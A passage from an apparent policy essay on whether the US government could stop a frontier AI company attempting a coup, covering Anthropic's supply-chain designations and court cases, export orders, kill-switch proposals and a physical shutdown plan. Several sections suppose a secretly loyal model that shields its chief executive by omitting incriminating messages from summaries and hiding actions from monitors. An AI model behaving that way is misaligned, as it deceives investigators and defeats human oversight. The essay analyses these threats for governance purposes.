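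The Defense Department made designations under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a defence system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology that an agency uses. Under section 4713, the agency must normally warn the supplier and let it respond, but it can act first if there is an urgent national security need. Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of only one earlier public use of either law, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

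#### The California court

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in California. It argued that the government was punishing it for its public views and had given it no chance to respond. The government first claimed that Anthropic had secret access to its models after delivering them to the military, but later withdrew the claim. It then argued instead that it did not trust the company because of its hostility in the press.

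Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, had denied the company a hearing and had misread the law. It pointed to several facts that made a real fear of sabotage hard to believe:

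- The department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the disputed limits were already in force.
- Hegseth had threatened days earlier to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential.
- The department went on negotiating a contract with Anthropic after designating it a risk.
- The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

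The judge also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, because the law gave him no such power. This part of the case matters most to a government that wants to restrain a company. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that Amazon and Google are military contractors and also supply Anthropic's cloud computing. If they had fully obeyed the ban, Anthropic could have lost the chips it uses for research and internal deployment as well as for customers. When the government wanted comparable restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei, Congress passed a law.

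#### The Washington court

Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI supplier during a war. On 25 September it ruled for the government by two votes to one.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found ample support for the department's view that Claude was a risk. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. The majority also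 held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Anthropic argued that the law was about malicious acts. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive, so the law can cover a supplier that trains restrictions into its own model. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson objected that contractors would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk being designated a security threat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, even though the government had abandoned its claim that the company could alter the deployed version.

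The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the laws use different words and Anthropic had some chance to contest the second designation but none to contest the first. But the courts disagreed about the government's motives. The California judge saw retaliation, while the Washington majority saw an ordinary refusal to buy on a supplier's terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

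If the Washington ruling stands, officials will easily be able to use section 4713 against a model with a secret loyalty. They would have to prove only that someone at the company might manipulate a product the agency uses, not what the chief executive intended. They could then order the model out of military systems, which would block one of the routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. Removal could take months, since the department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The company could keep using the model itself.

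### The export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of companies that defend networks and run infrastructure. The same day, it released Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, to the public.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic switched them off for all customers, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The company probably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models.

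The order's wording covered only foreigners, but it led to Americans losing access to two leading models too, and the government did not have to enter a building or persuade a judge. As written, the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it came closer than any other measure of 2026 to regulating what happened inside a company. But Harris and Cho describe its effect only on customers, and it left Anthropic's American staff free to use both models.

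### The release of GPT-5.6

The government got OpenAI to limit a release without ordering it to. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still off, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had asked for this and that it had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman told customers he had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

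The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such requests are voluntary only in name, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but the timing fits its argument, since the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic ten days after the June executive order disclaimed any licensing regime.

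*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of companies that could use their strongest cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. Emil Michael of the Super Intelligence Force has since threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

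### Hurting a company's business and stopping a plot

These cases show that the government can hurt an AI company's business within days, but they are weaker evidence that it can do lasting damage. Anthropic told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and some defence contractors stopped using its models. Yet its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American app store the day after the designation.

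None of the measures was meant to control a company's use of its own model. The designations removed Claude from government systems, the export order removed two models from customers, and the pressure on OpenAI delayed a launch. Each worked because the company wanted to sell its models. A chief executive who already has the model he needs might not mind losing sales for two months. A ban on sales could help him, since the chips that had been serving customers would be free for his own work.

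The companies also obeyed. Anthropic switched off its models itself and challenged the designations in court, and OpenAI accepted the government's request. These cases show how much power the government has over managers who expect to stay in business. A chief executive planning to take over the state may not care about staying in business, so officials who have seen companies comply with an export order or a request could wrongly expect the same of a plotter.

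An export order might still disrupt a plot indirectly. Losing the main product would alarm the company's directors, lenders and staff, and some of them might question what the chief executive was doing. The directors, unlike the government, can dismiss him. The order would also give officials a reason to talk to the company's engineers about who had access to the model.

### Seizing a company without Congress

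Officials who did not trust a company's leaders to obey an order might want to take over the company. The leading case on whether a president can do this alone is the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, because he expected a strike to halt production. The companies sued. A district judge ruled against Truman at the end of April, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills while the case continued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the seizure was unlawful.

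Justice Hugo Black, writing for the court, held that a president's power must come from the Constitution or from Congress, and that no law authorised the seizure. The Defense Production Act did allow some requisitions in 1952, but Truman's lawyers said its procedure was too slow for the crisis. Judges now use Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion more than Black's. Jackson distinguished three situations:

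1. The president acts with Congress's authorisation, and his power is at its greatest.
2. Congress has said nothing, and the outcome depends on events and necessity more than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the will of Congress, and his power is at its lowest.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes but had chosen other remedies.

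A president would have a stronger legal case for taking over an AI company that was plotting to seize power than Truman had for seizing the steel mills in 1952. The steel companies had broken no law, whereas a president who moved against a coup would be enforcing the criminal law, as the Constitution requires. Congress has never considered whether the president may take over an AI company, so a judge might put the case in Justice Jackson's second category, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The company would reply that Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953 and never restored it. The government would also have to pay for the company if it took it.

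In the steel case, Sawyer had no staff who could run a steel industry, so he told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Because so few officials understand AI, an agency that seized an AI company would be tempted to do the same, which could leave the plotter in charge. Seizing particular servers under a warrant would avoid this problem and most of the constitutional argument.

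The other problem is that courts take time. The government held the mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled. In a 60-day plot, an unlawful seizure could last long enough to save the state, but also long enough for a dishonest president to copy a company's model weights and put his own people in charge. A later ruling could not undo what he had learned.

### Proposals for new powers

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). After an incident, the homeland security secretary could order a company to use that ability, but would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the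 Director of National Intelligence. Orders would have to be proportionate, starting with steps such as limiting access, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Inspectors could check that the company had complied.

The bill would do little against the chief executive in the earlier example. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, but only if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it, which excludes a model kept private. Most of the triggers also concern systems that escape their developer's control, for example by pursuing unintended goals, so they would not apply to a secretly loyal model that does what its developer intended. Such a model might still trigger the bill by hiding its actions from monitoring systems.

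The order would also depend on the company to carry it out. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. A company with Anthropic's annualised revenue in May takes in about $129 million a day, so about nine days' revenue would cover the maximum fines for a 60-day plot. To help stop a company from seizing power, the bill would have to cover models that the company has never sold, count deliberate misuse as an incident and let officials send the order to the cloud provider as well.

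A licensing law could apply earlier in a model's development. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a system in which developers would need approval before they trained a model, released its weights or sold access to it, much as aircraft makers and drug companies do now. They conclude that agencies could not create such a system without a new law. They think it would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, partly because the amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They are more worried that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI. The government would at least learn of a planned model from the application for a training licence, but someone would still have to check who used the model afterwards.

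#### Powers that officials could abuse

The main objection to all these proposals is that officials could use the new powers to seize power themselves. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the most likely plotters, and a president who could switch off any model could shut down those of companies that resisted him and spare those of a company that cooperated. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a kill switch was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency.

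The Anthropic case gives this objection some support. In the first known use of the designation laws against an American company, one court found that the government was punishing a critic. A court in Washington upheld a second designation over the same dispute, so the evidence of abuse is contested. If that ruling stands, a government can already exclude a supplier from its systems without showing that the supplier meant any harm. Officials may want that freedom so they can stop a company from seizing power, but every later administration would have it too.

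A president can already use export orders and informal pressure against AI companies with little supervision from judges, so the danger of abuse would remain even if Congress created no new powers. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to give the executive a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Compared with the informal system of 2026, such a law could both strengthen the government against a company trying to seize power and make abuse by the government harder.

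Foreign-intelligence surveillance law suggests how to combine speed with review. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance at once but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let officials freeze a model and preserve its logs immediately, and the order would lapse after a week unless a judge extended it. Since most alarms would be false, an honest company would usually lose a week's use of one model, and officials could use its records to check whether the alarm was justified. The judge could hear the case in private, but Congress would need to receive a copy of every order, because a president could otherwise freeze his opponents' models for a week at a time, starting a few days before an election.

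## Whether agencies that depend on a company would act against it

Officials may have good evidence against a company and the legal power to act, and still hold back because their own agencies depend on its models. This reluctance would probably be strongest in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which use frontier models heavily and employ many of the technical experts the government would need to counter a plot.

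### Frontier models in defence and intelligence work

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform where its staff can use AI models for unclassified work. More than 1.3 million staff had used it by May 2026, according to the department.

In February 2026 the US military relied on one company, Anthropic, for AI on its classified systems, where Claude was the only model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, which cites Axios. Analysts reached Claude partly through Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir. They used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then used Claude to pick out possible targets, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic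 AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a repost of a BBC report. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Claude reportedly played a part in the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 and in the war against Iran that began on 28 February.

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, adopted a newer Anthropic model even after the department had turned against the company. By April it was using Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's best hacking model, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, citing the Financial Times, reports that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency in June to adapt the model. It is unclear whether the NSA had used the model in a live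 operation, and the agency would not confirm or deny the report.

Most of these details come from anonymous sources. Agencies don't publish what they do on classified networks, so outsiders can't tell how much work would stop if one supplier disappeared.

### The withdrawal from Anthropic's products

The government broke with Anthropic even though some agencies depended on it. Trump's ban of 27 February 2026 gave agencies that already relied on the company's products six months to stop using them. The United States attacked Iran the next day, and the six-month period let the military keep using Claude in the first part of the war.

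Replacing Claude was slow partly for technical reasons. Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, which contained many prompts and workflows made with Anthropic's programming tool. Meanwhile, some officials went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

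Some staff also delayed on purpose. The Reuters story *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Military Times, 2026) describes Pentagon employees "slow-rolling" the move away from Claude because they were still using it to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to stall, hoping the two sides would settle. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

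The six-month period ended in late August with the work unfinished. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of it was done. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven had switched "months ago". On 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

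People familiar with the work told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, in intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. They also said staff had used it throughout the dispute, including through Maven, which seems to conflict with what Michael said in September. Nobody has published records that would settle the matter.

It is also unclear whether the withdrawal is complete. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports the same statement from the department that the BBC received. But when a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he ruled out only some uses. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying "Not for sort of war activities", nor for supply-chain work or tasks that Anthropic refuses to allow. In May he had described Mythos as a separate national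 security matter, so the NSA may have kept using it.

The 220 days are nearly four times as long as the 60-day plot in the earlier example. If Claude had had a secret loyalty, it could have kept handling intelligence and drafting briefs for much of that time. But the government could probably move faster in a real emergency. Few of the staff who had to give up Claude seem to have thought it dangerous, and a department that feared sabotage could disconnect a model the same day if it accepted the disruption. The NSA has already had to give up a model at short notice. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the agency had lost access by 24 June.

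Commanders in the middle of a war might not accept such a disruption. The department kept using Claude in operations while its lawyers told judges that the product was a security risk. Its leaders may never have believed this, as the California ruling suggests, in which case they might act faster against a danger they took seriously. If they did believe it, they thought for seven months that losing Claude would be worse.

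### SpaceX in June 2025

A company can also threaten to withdraw its services before the government acts against it. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies. Musk replied the same day that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, its crewed spacecraft. Fortune's *Musk’s threat to decommission Dragon space capsule* (2025) notes that Dragon was the only American vehicle that could carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station, so without it NASA would have had to depend on Russia. Musk dropped the threat hours later, after a stranger advised him to cool off, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceX could begin 'decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft'* (2025).

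The White House then looked into whether it could do without SpaceX. It told the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of the company's federal contracts, worth about $22 billion, according to a Reuters story on GDN Online. One person familiar with the order said the purpose was "political ammunition". On 9 June an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, asked agencies to list each contract's value and say whether a competitor could do the work. Officials concluded that most of the contracts were critical to defence or to NASA, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

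Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, warning against depending on one unpredictable billionaire and asking for contingency plans. Other countries had already begun looking for alternatives to SpaceX's satellites, according to Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025). The US government instead became more dependent on SpaceX. In May 2026 the Defense Department made the company, which had by then absorbed xAI, one of its AI suppliers for classified networks, in addition to its work launching satellites and building spy satellites.

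Substitutes probably explain much of the difference between the two cases. Three American rivals had models that could replace Claude, though many users thought them worse, while no American company could replace Dragon. If a frontier AI company pulled far ahead of its rivals, agencies would have no substitute for it either.

The SpaceX review is still weak evidence about how agencies would respond to a power grab. Nobody had accused the company of plotting against the state, and officials had good reason not to cancel useful contracts over a personal quarrel. Russia relied on the Wagner mercenaries in Ukraine until weeks before they mutinied in 2023, but President Putin still decided that he had to respond to the mutiny.

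The harm an AI company could do by withdrawing its models depends on where they run. If an agency sends its requests to the company's own servers, the company can cut it off within minutes. A copy on a classified network is harder to cut off. The government dropped its claim in court that Anthropic could alter the version it had delivered, so the company presumably couldn't switch that version off either. Anthropic also promised a smooth transition if the department stopped using its models, but a chief executive planning a coup would either not make that promise or break it. Even a copy he couldn't switch off would soon be out of date without his company's updates and engineers.

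### Experts and models that belong to the suspect

An agency that needs a supplier's engineers to run a model may also need them to find out what is wrong with it. Suppose a company with engineers inside the NSA came under suspicion. The officials who understood its model best would have learned much of what they knew from those engineers, and sending the engineers away might disrupt a hacking operation against another country. But an engineer who works in an agency every day has cleared colleagues to talk to, so he could report a plot more easily than someone at the company's headquarters.

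Analysts might even use a company's own model to investigate it. If the model is secretly loyal to the chief executive, it can protect him simply by leaving out evidence. Suppose investigators obtain 10,000 of his messages, five of which reveal the plot, and ask the model to find anything suspicious. It returns a summary that omits those five. An analyst who checks 200 messages at random has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of the five, and would have to read about 3,700 to raise that chance to 90 per cent.

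A second model from another supplier would help a great deal, because the analyst could read the messages on which the two models disagreed. This works only if the second model does not share the first one's loyalty to the company and investigators already suspect the first one when they start. An official several steps up the chain of command who receives a one-page brief about the company may not know which model helped to write it.

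### Damage to markets and the race with China

Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in March 2013 that some banks had become so large that it was "difficult for us to prosecute them", because criminal charges could hurt the national or even world economy. Three months earlier, the British bank HSBC had agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures that let drug cartels launder money, and prosecutors had agreed to drop the charges if it reformed. Republican staff on a House committee reported in 2016 that the Justice Department's leaders had overruled prosecutors who wanted to take the bank to court.

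Prosecutors had reason to worry that criminal charges could destroy a large company. In 2002 they charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. The firm collapsed, and most of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs, before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. But officials may have exaggerated the danger. Attorney General Eric Holder said in May 2013 that no bank was too big to prosecute, and a year later Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty without causing a financial crisis.

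Bringing charges against a frontier AI company could do more damage to markets now that these companies have sold shares to the public. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the largest share sale in history, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the shares sold that day were about 5 per cent of the total. If the price halved, most of the loss would fall on founders, staff and early investors, but the early investors include Amazon and Google, whose shares are owned by millions of people.

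Officials already face complaints about hurting Anthropic's share price. The day after the company's listing, while its shares were falling, Michael repeated that it was a supply-chain risk. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, objected that it was "Maybe not the day to be on CNBC". Michael can't have caused all of the decline, because the shares had already dropped about 10 per cent from the previous day's close before regular trading began.

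Competition with China gives officials another reason to hesitate. Jay Clayton told AI executives at the White House that keeping the lead in AI mattered most for American national security, according to cash.ch's *US-Geheimdienstkoordinator Clayton bekommt KI-Rolle*. Closing one of the few leading companies for a month could cost the country part of that lead. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument when they asked the appeals court in Washington to reconsider its ruling against Anthropic. They warned that the ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

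Both worries are mostly about the company, not the person who runs it. When Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, after 33 years, its chief financial officer took over temporarily. If prosecutors charged an AI company's chief executive but let the company stay open, they would avoid much of the economic harm, and its researchers could go back to competing with China. Prosecutors would first have to make sure that the replacement was not part of the plot.

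### Officials with reasons to side with the company

#### Jobs

AI companies are hiring people from the agencies that would investigate them. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024, and that Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Most of the industry's counter-intelligence jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, and top corporate security chiefs can earn millions.

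An investigator who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient with it, as some bank examiners may have been. He may also find it hard to believe that his former boss is working for a criminal. But former officials could also make a plot harder. Nakasone sits on the OpenAI board's safety and security committee, and a director with his background would know what an intelligence operation looks like and whom to call about it. A chief executive who needed the board's trust would have to deceive such people as well.

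Some people work for the government and a technology company at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including OpenAI's product chief and Palantir's technology chief, as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it.

#### Government shareholdings

In June 2026 Trump confirmed that officials were discussing whether the government should take stakes in leading AI companies and share the profits with the public. Under one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 per cent stake. If the government owned half of a company worth $1.5 trillion, it would lose $75 billion on paper if the shares fell by 10 per cent. If the fund paid households a dividend, voters would notice the fall too.

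A stake of 50 per cent could also make the company easier to control, provided the shares carried votes. A small stake without votes would give the government a reason to protect the share price but little influence over the managers. The government already has some similar holdings. In 2025, for example, it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters.

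#### A president who supports the company's leader

The attorney general and the director of the FBI answer to the president, who can also pardon federal crimes. If the president trusts a company's chief executive or needs his help in the next election, an investigation may never start. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and then worked in the White House. They quarreled five months after the inauguration, which shows how quickly such an alliance can end. By contrast, Trump said in February 2026 that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, but around the end of September he met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, twice in a week and called him "great".

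A plotter backed by the president would still face Congress, the courts and the states. State prosecutors can bring charges under state law, which the president cannot pardon. But states have no intelligence agencies or army, and a governor would struggle to get classified evidence from a hostile White House.

### Agencies that punish defiance

There is a good argument that officials would act despite all this, because agencies are protective of their authority. MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI* reports that Michael objected in February that the military should not have to call Amodei "for permission to shoot down" enemy drones. Rather than just stop buying from Anthropic, the department tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with the company, and Judge Lin found that it wanted to make a public example of it. In the SpaceX case, the White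 House was preparing to retaliate within days of Musk's insults. If officials react like this to a contract dispute and a quarrel on social media, they would presumably react much more strongly to an attempt to take over the government.

Agencies that depend on a company would probably act against it if it openly tried to seize power. A company planning to do so covertly would avoid open conflict with them. It would accept their contract terms, send engineers when asked and sell them a model that never refused an order. A model secretly loyal to the company could seem more obedient than its competitors until the company needed it. The Defense Department's intolerance of defiance therefore protects it against a company that defies it openly, but may make it more likely to choose a supplier that is hiding its intentions.

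Punishing companies for restricting military use of their models could also remove a safeguard. The 17 former officials argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a supply-chain designation. A company that has seen what happened to Anthropic might hesitate to sell the military a model that refuses some orders, even orders to help with a coup.

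### Several suppliers and government-run models

Michael has said that relying on one model was a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute with Anthropic. On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), it was unclear whether all eight already had permission to run their systems on those networks.

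The department has eight suppliers, but it can probably choose among only three leading closed models, from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the computers. Maven is also still a single platform controlled by one company, whichever model runs inside it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomes the change partly because users who compare several models learn that they don't all work the same way. They may then trust each one a little less blindly.

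Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop one only if the others have room to take over its work. If a government drops one of two equal suppliers, the other has to double its output, but if it drops one of four, the other three each have to produce a third more. A government that wanted to act quickly would pay for that spare capacity in advance and keep certified replacements ready, so that it would not have to wait 12 to 18 months for one. It could also practise by switching off one supplier for a day without warning. The withdrawal from Anthropic was expensive, but it gave the department practice, and the department could probably replace a model faster now than it could in February 2026.

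Even if agencies buy from several suppliers, nearly all their staff may end up using one company's models if those are far better than the rest. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home.

The government can also run models on its own computers. The department's new suppliers include companies that release model weights for anyone to download. Once the government has a copy of a model, the company can't withdraw it, or change it without the government's help. But any secret loyalty in the model would also be in the government's copy, so officials would still have to test for it. Open models have usually been weaker than the best closed ones.

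If the government trained its own model, it would not need the company. But training one would be expensive, and the government would have to compete with companies for researchers. The larger problem is that it could give a president exclusive access to a powerful model, which Davidson and colleagues count among the main risk factors for a coup.

A modest government-run model would be enough for some of the investigative work, such as searching a chief executive's messages or comparing access logs with a list of employees. The FBI could keep an older open model for this purpose, on computers that no frontier AI company maintains, and have staff from outside the Defense Department check it.

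## The state's monopoly on force

Even if an agency loses its best AI model in a dispute with a supplier, the government still has the police and the army. Many people who doubt that a company could seize power start from this fact. In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory.

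Weber's definition allows for other people using force. Burglars use it illegally, and security guards use it with the state's permission. The most important word in the definition is "successfully", because it makes the monopoly depend on whether people actually obey. Weber was speaking in Munich during a revolution, and that spring the city was briefly the capital of a soviet republic.

### The argument from force

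The sceptical argument about AI companies has five premises:

1. A company has no army, while the state has a very large one.
2. The police can arrest the company's leaders.
3. Its data centres stand at known addresses.
4. Those data centres need electricity and network links from outside.
5. Soldiers and police obey the state.

If all five are true, the state can stop a company whenever it decides to, however good the company's models are.

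Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that the United States can't tolerate an "independent power structure" built on AI. He thinks that if Anthropic doesn't accept a subordinate position, the government will destroy it or remove Dario Amodei. An UnHerd article (2026) on the same dispute says the alternative to serving the state is being "a pirate ship to be scuttled". The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, makes a milder argument in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*. It says the people have given the state "an effective monopoly on violence", and that only the democratic process may decide how to use it.

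By December 2026, neither of Thompson's options had come about. Anthropic had kept its limits on military use, lost its place in most of the Defense Department's systems, and sold shares to the public with Amodei still in charge. Thompson could reply that the government had no need to go further because, as he said at the time, the models of early 2026 obviously didn't rival the US military. If that is right, nobody has yet seen how the government treats a company whose models do.

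The blogger Noah Smith agrees with Thompson. In his Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he points out that Americans may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. He concludes that any state will try to take control of frontier AI once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

But Smith also writes that if the state acted too late and one company controlled a superintelligence, the company's chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth" and the US government just "another legacy organization". So on his account, the state has a strong motive to act early but might not do so in time.

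### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought the head of an AI company might be able to overthrow the government, but he expected the government to step in first. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted a government-led project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Defense Department much as Boeing does, without the government necessarily owning them, and with a few hundred researchers at a secure site.

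Aschenbrenner was sure that the government would get involved, but not that it would do so early or competently. In his own example, the atomic bomb, the government was slow. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in a 1939 letter, but the full-scale American effort began only in December 1941. In the meantime Enrico Fermi, a leading physicist, waited months to get $6,000 for his research.

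He also notes that private companies make parts for American nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished weapon. Frontier AI is almost the reverse, since the company owns the finished model and the government pays to use it.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) checked the forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. The export order and the White House accord came later that year, but they left the companies in charge of their models. A takeover was still just a proposal in August, when *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) called for one, but only if investors abandoned the companies. Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed, so he may still be right.

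### A physical shutdown

Even if officials had evidence of a plot, signed warrants and the president's support, agents would have to arrest the chief executive and secure the data centre within minutes of each other. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy in about 13 minutes. If agents reached the data centre a few hours after the arrest, the chief executive's aides would have had time to send a model almost anywhere.

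1. *Arrests.* Agents detain the chief executive and the few people who can give the models orders, and take their phones and laptops before anyone can send a command. This is the easiest step physically. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he defied a wartime labour order.

2. *Network links.* Telecoms companies switch off the fibre connections to the data centres, or crews disconnect them on site. This stops AI agents from attacking outside computers and keeps the weights from leaving.

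3. *Cloud accounts.* Cloud providers lock the company out of its accounts and give investigators control. According to Thompson, Anthropic relies on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for hosting, so three court orders could cut the company off from much of its computing power without anyone forcing a door.

4. *Offices.* Agents enter the headquarters, move staff away from their keyboards and take over the administrators' accounts. They would need some of the company's own engineers to help, because outsiders wouldn't know which cluster does what.

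5. *Weights.* Investigators use the logs to list every place a copy has gone, such as backups, employees' computers and customers' networks, and seize or seal each one. They could never be sure they had found them all, and Barnett considers it prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy of a model is gone.

6. *Power.* The electricity company disconnects the site. Agents would do this last if they could, because switching off the chips erases their working memory, which may hold evidence of what the models were doing.

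#### The largest data centre

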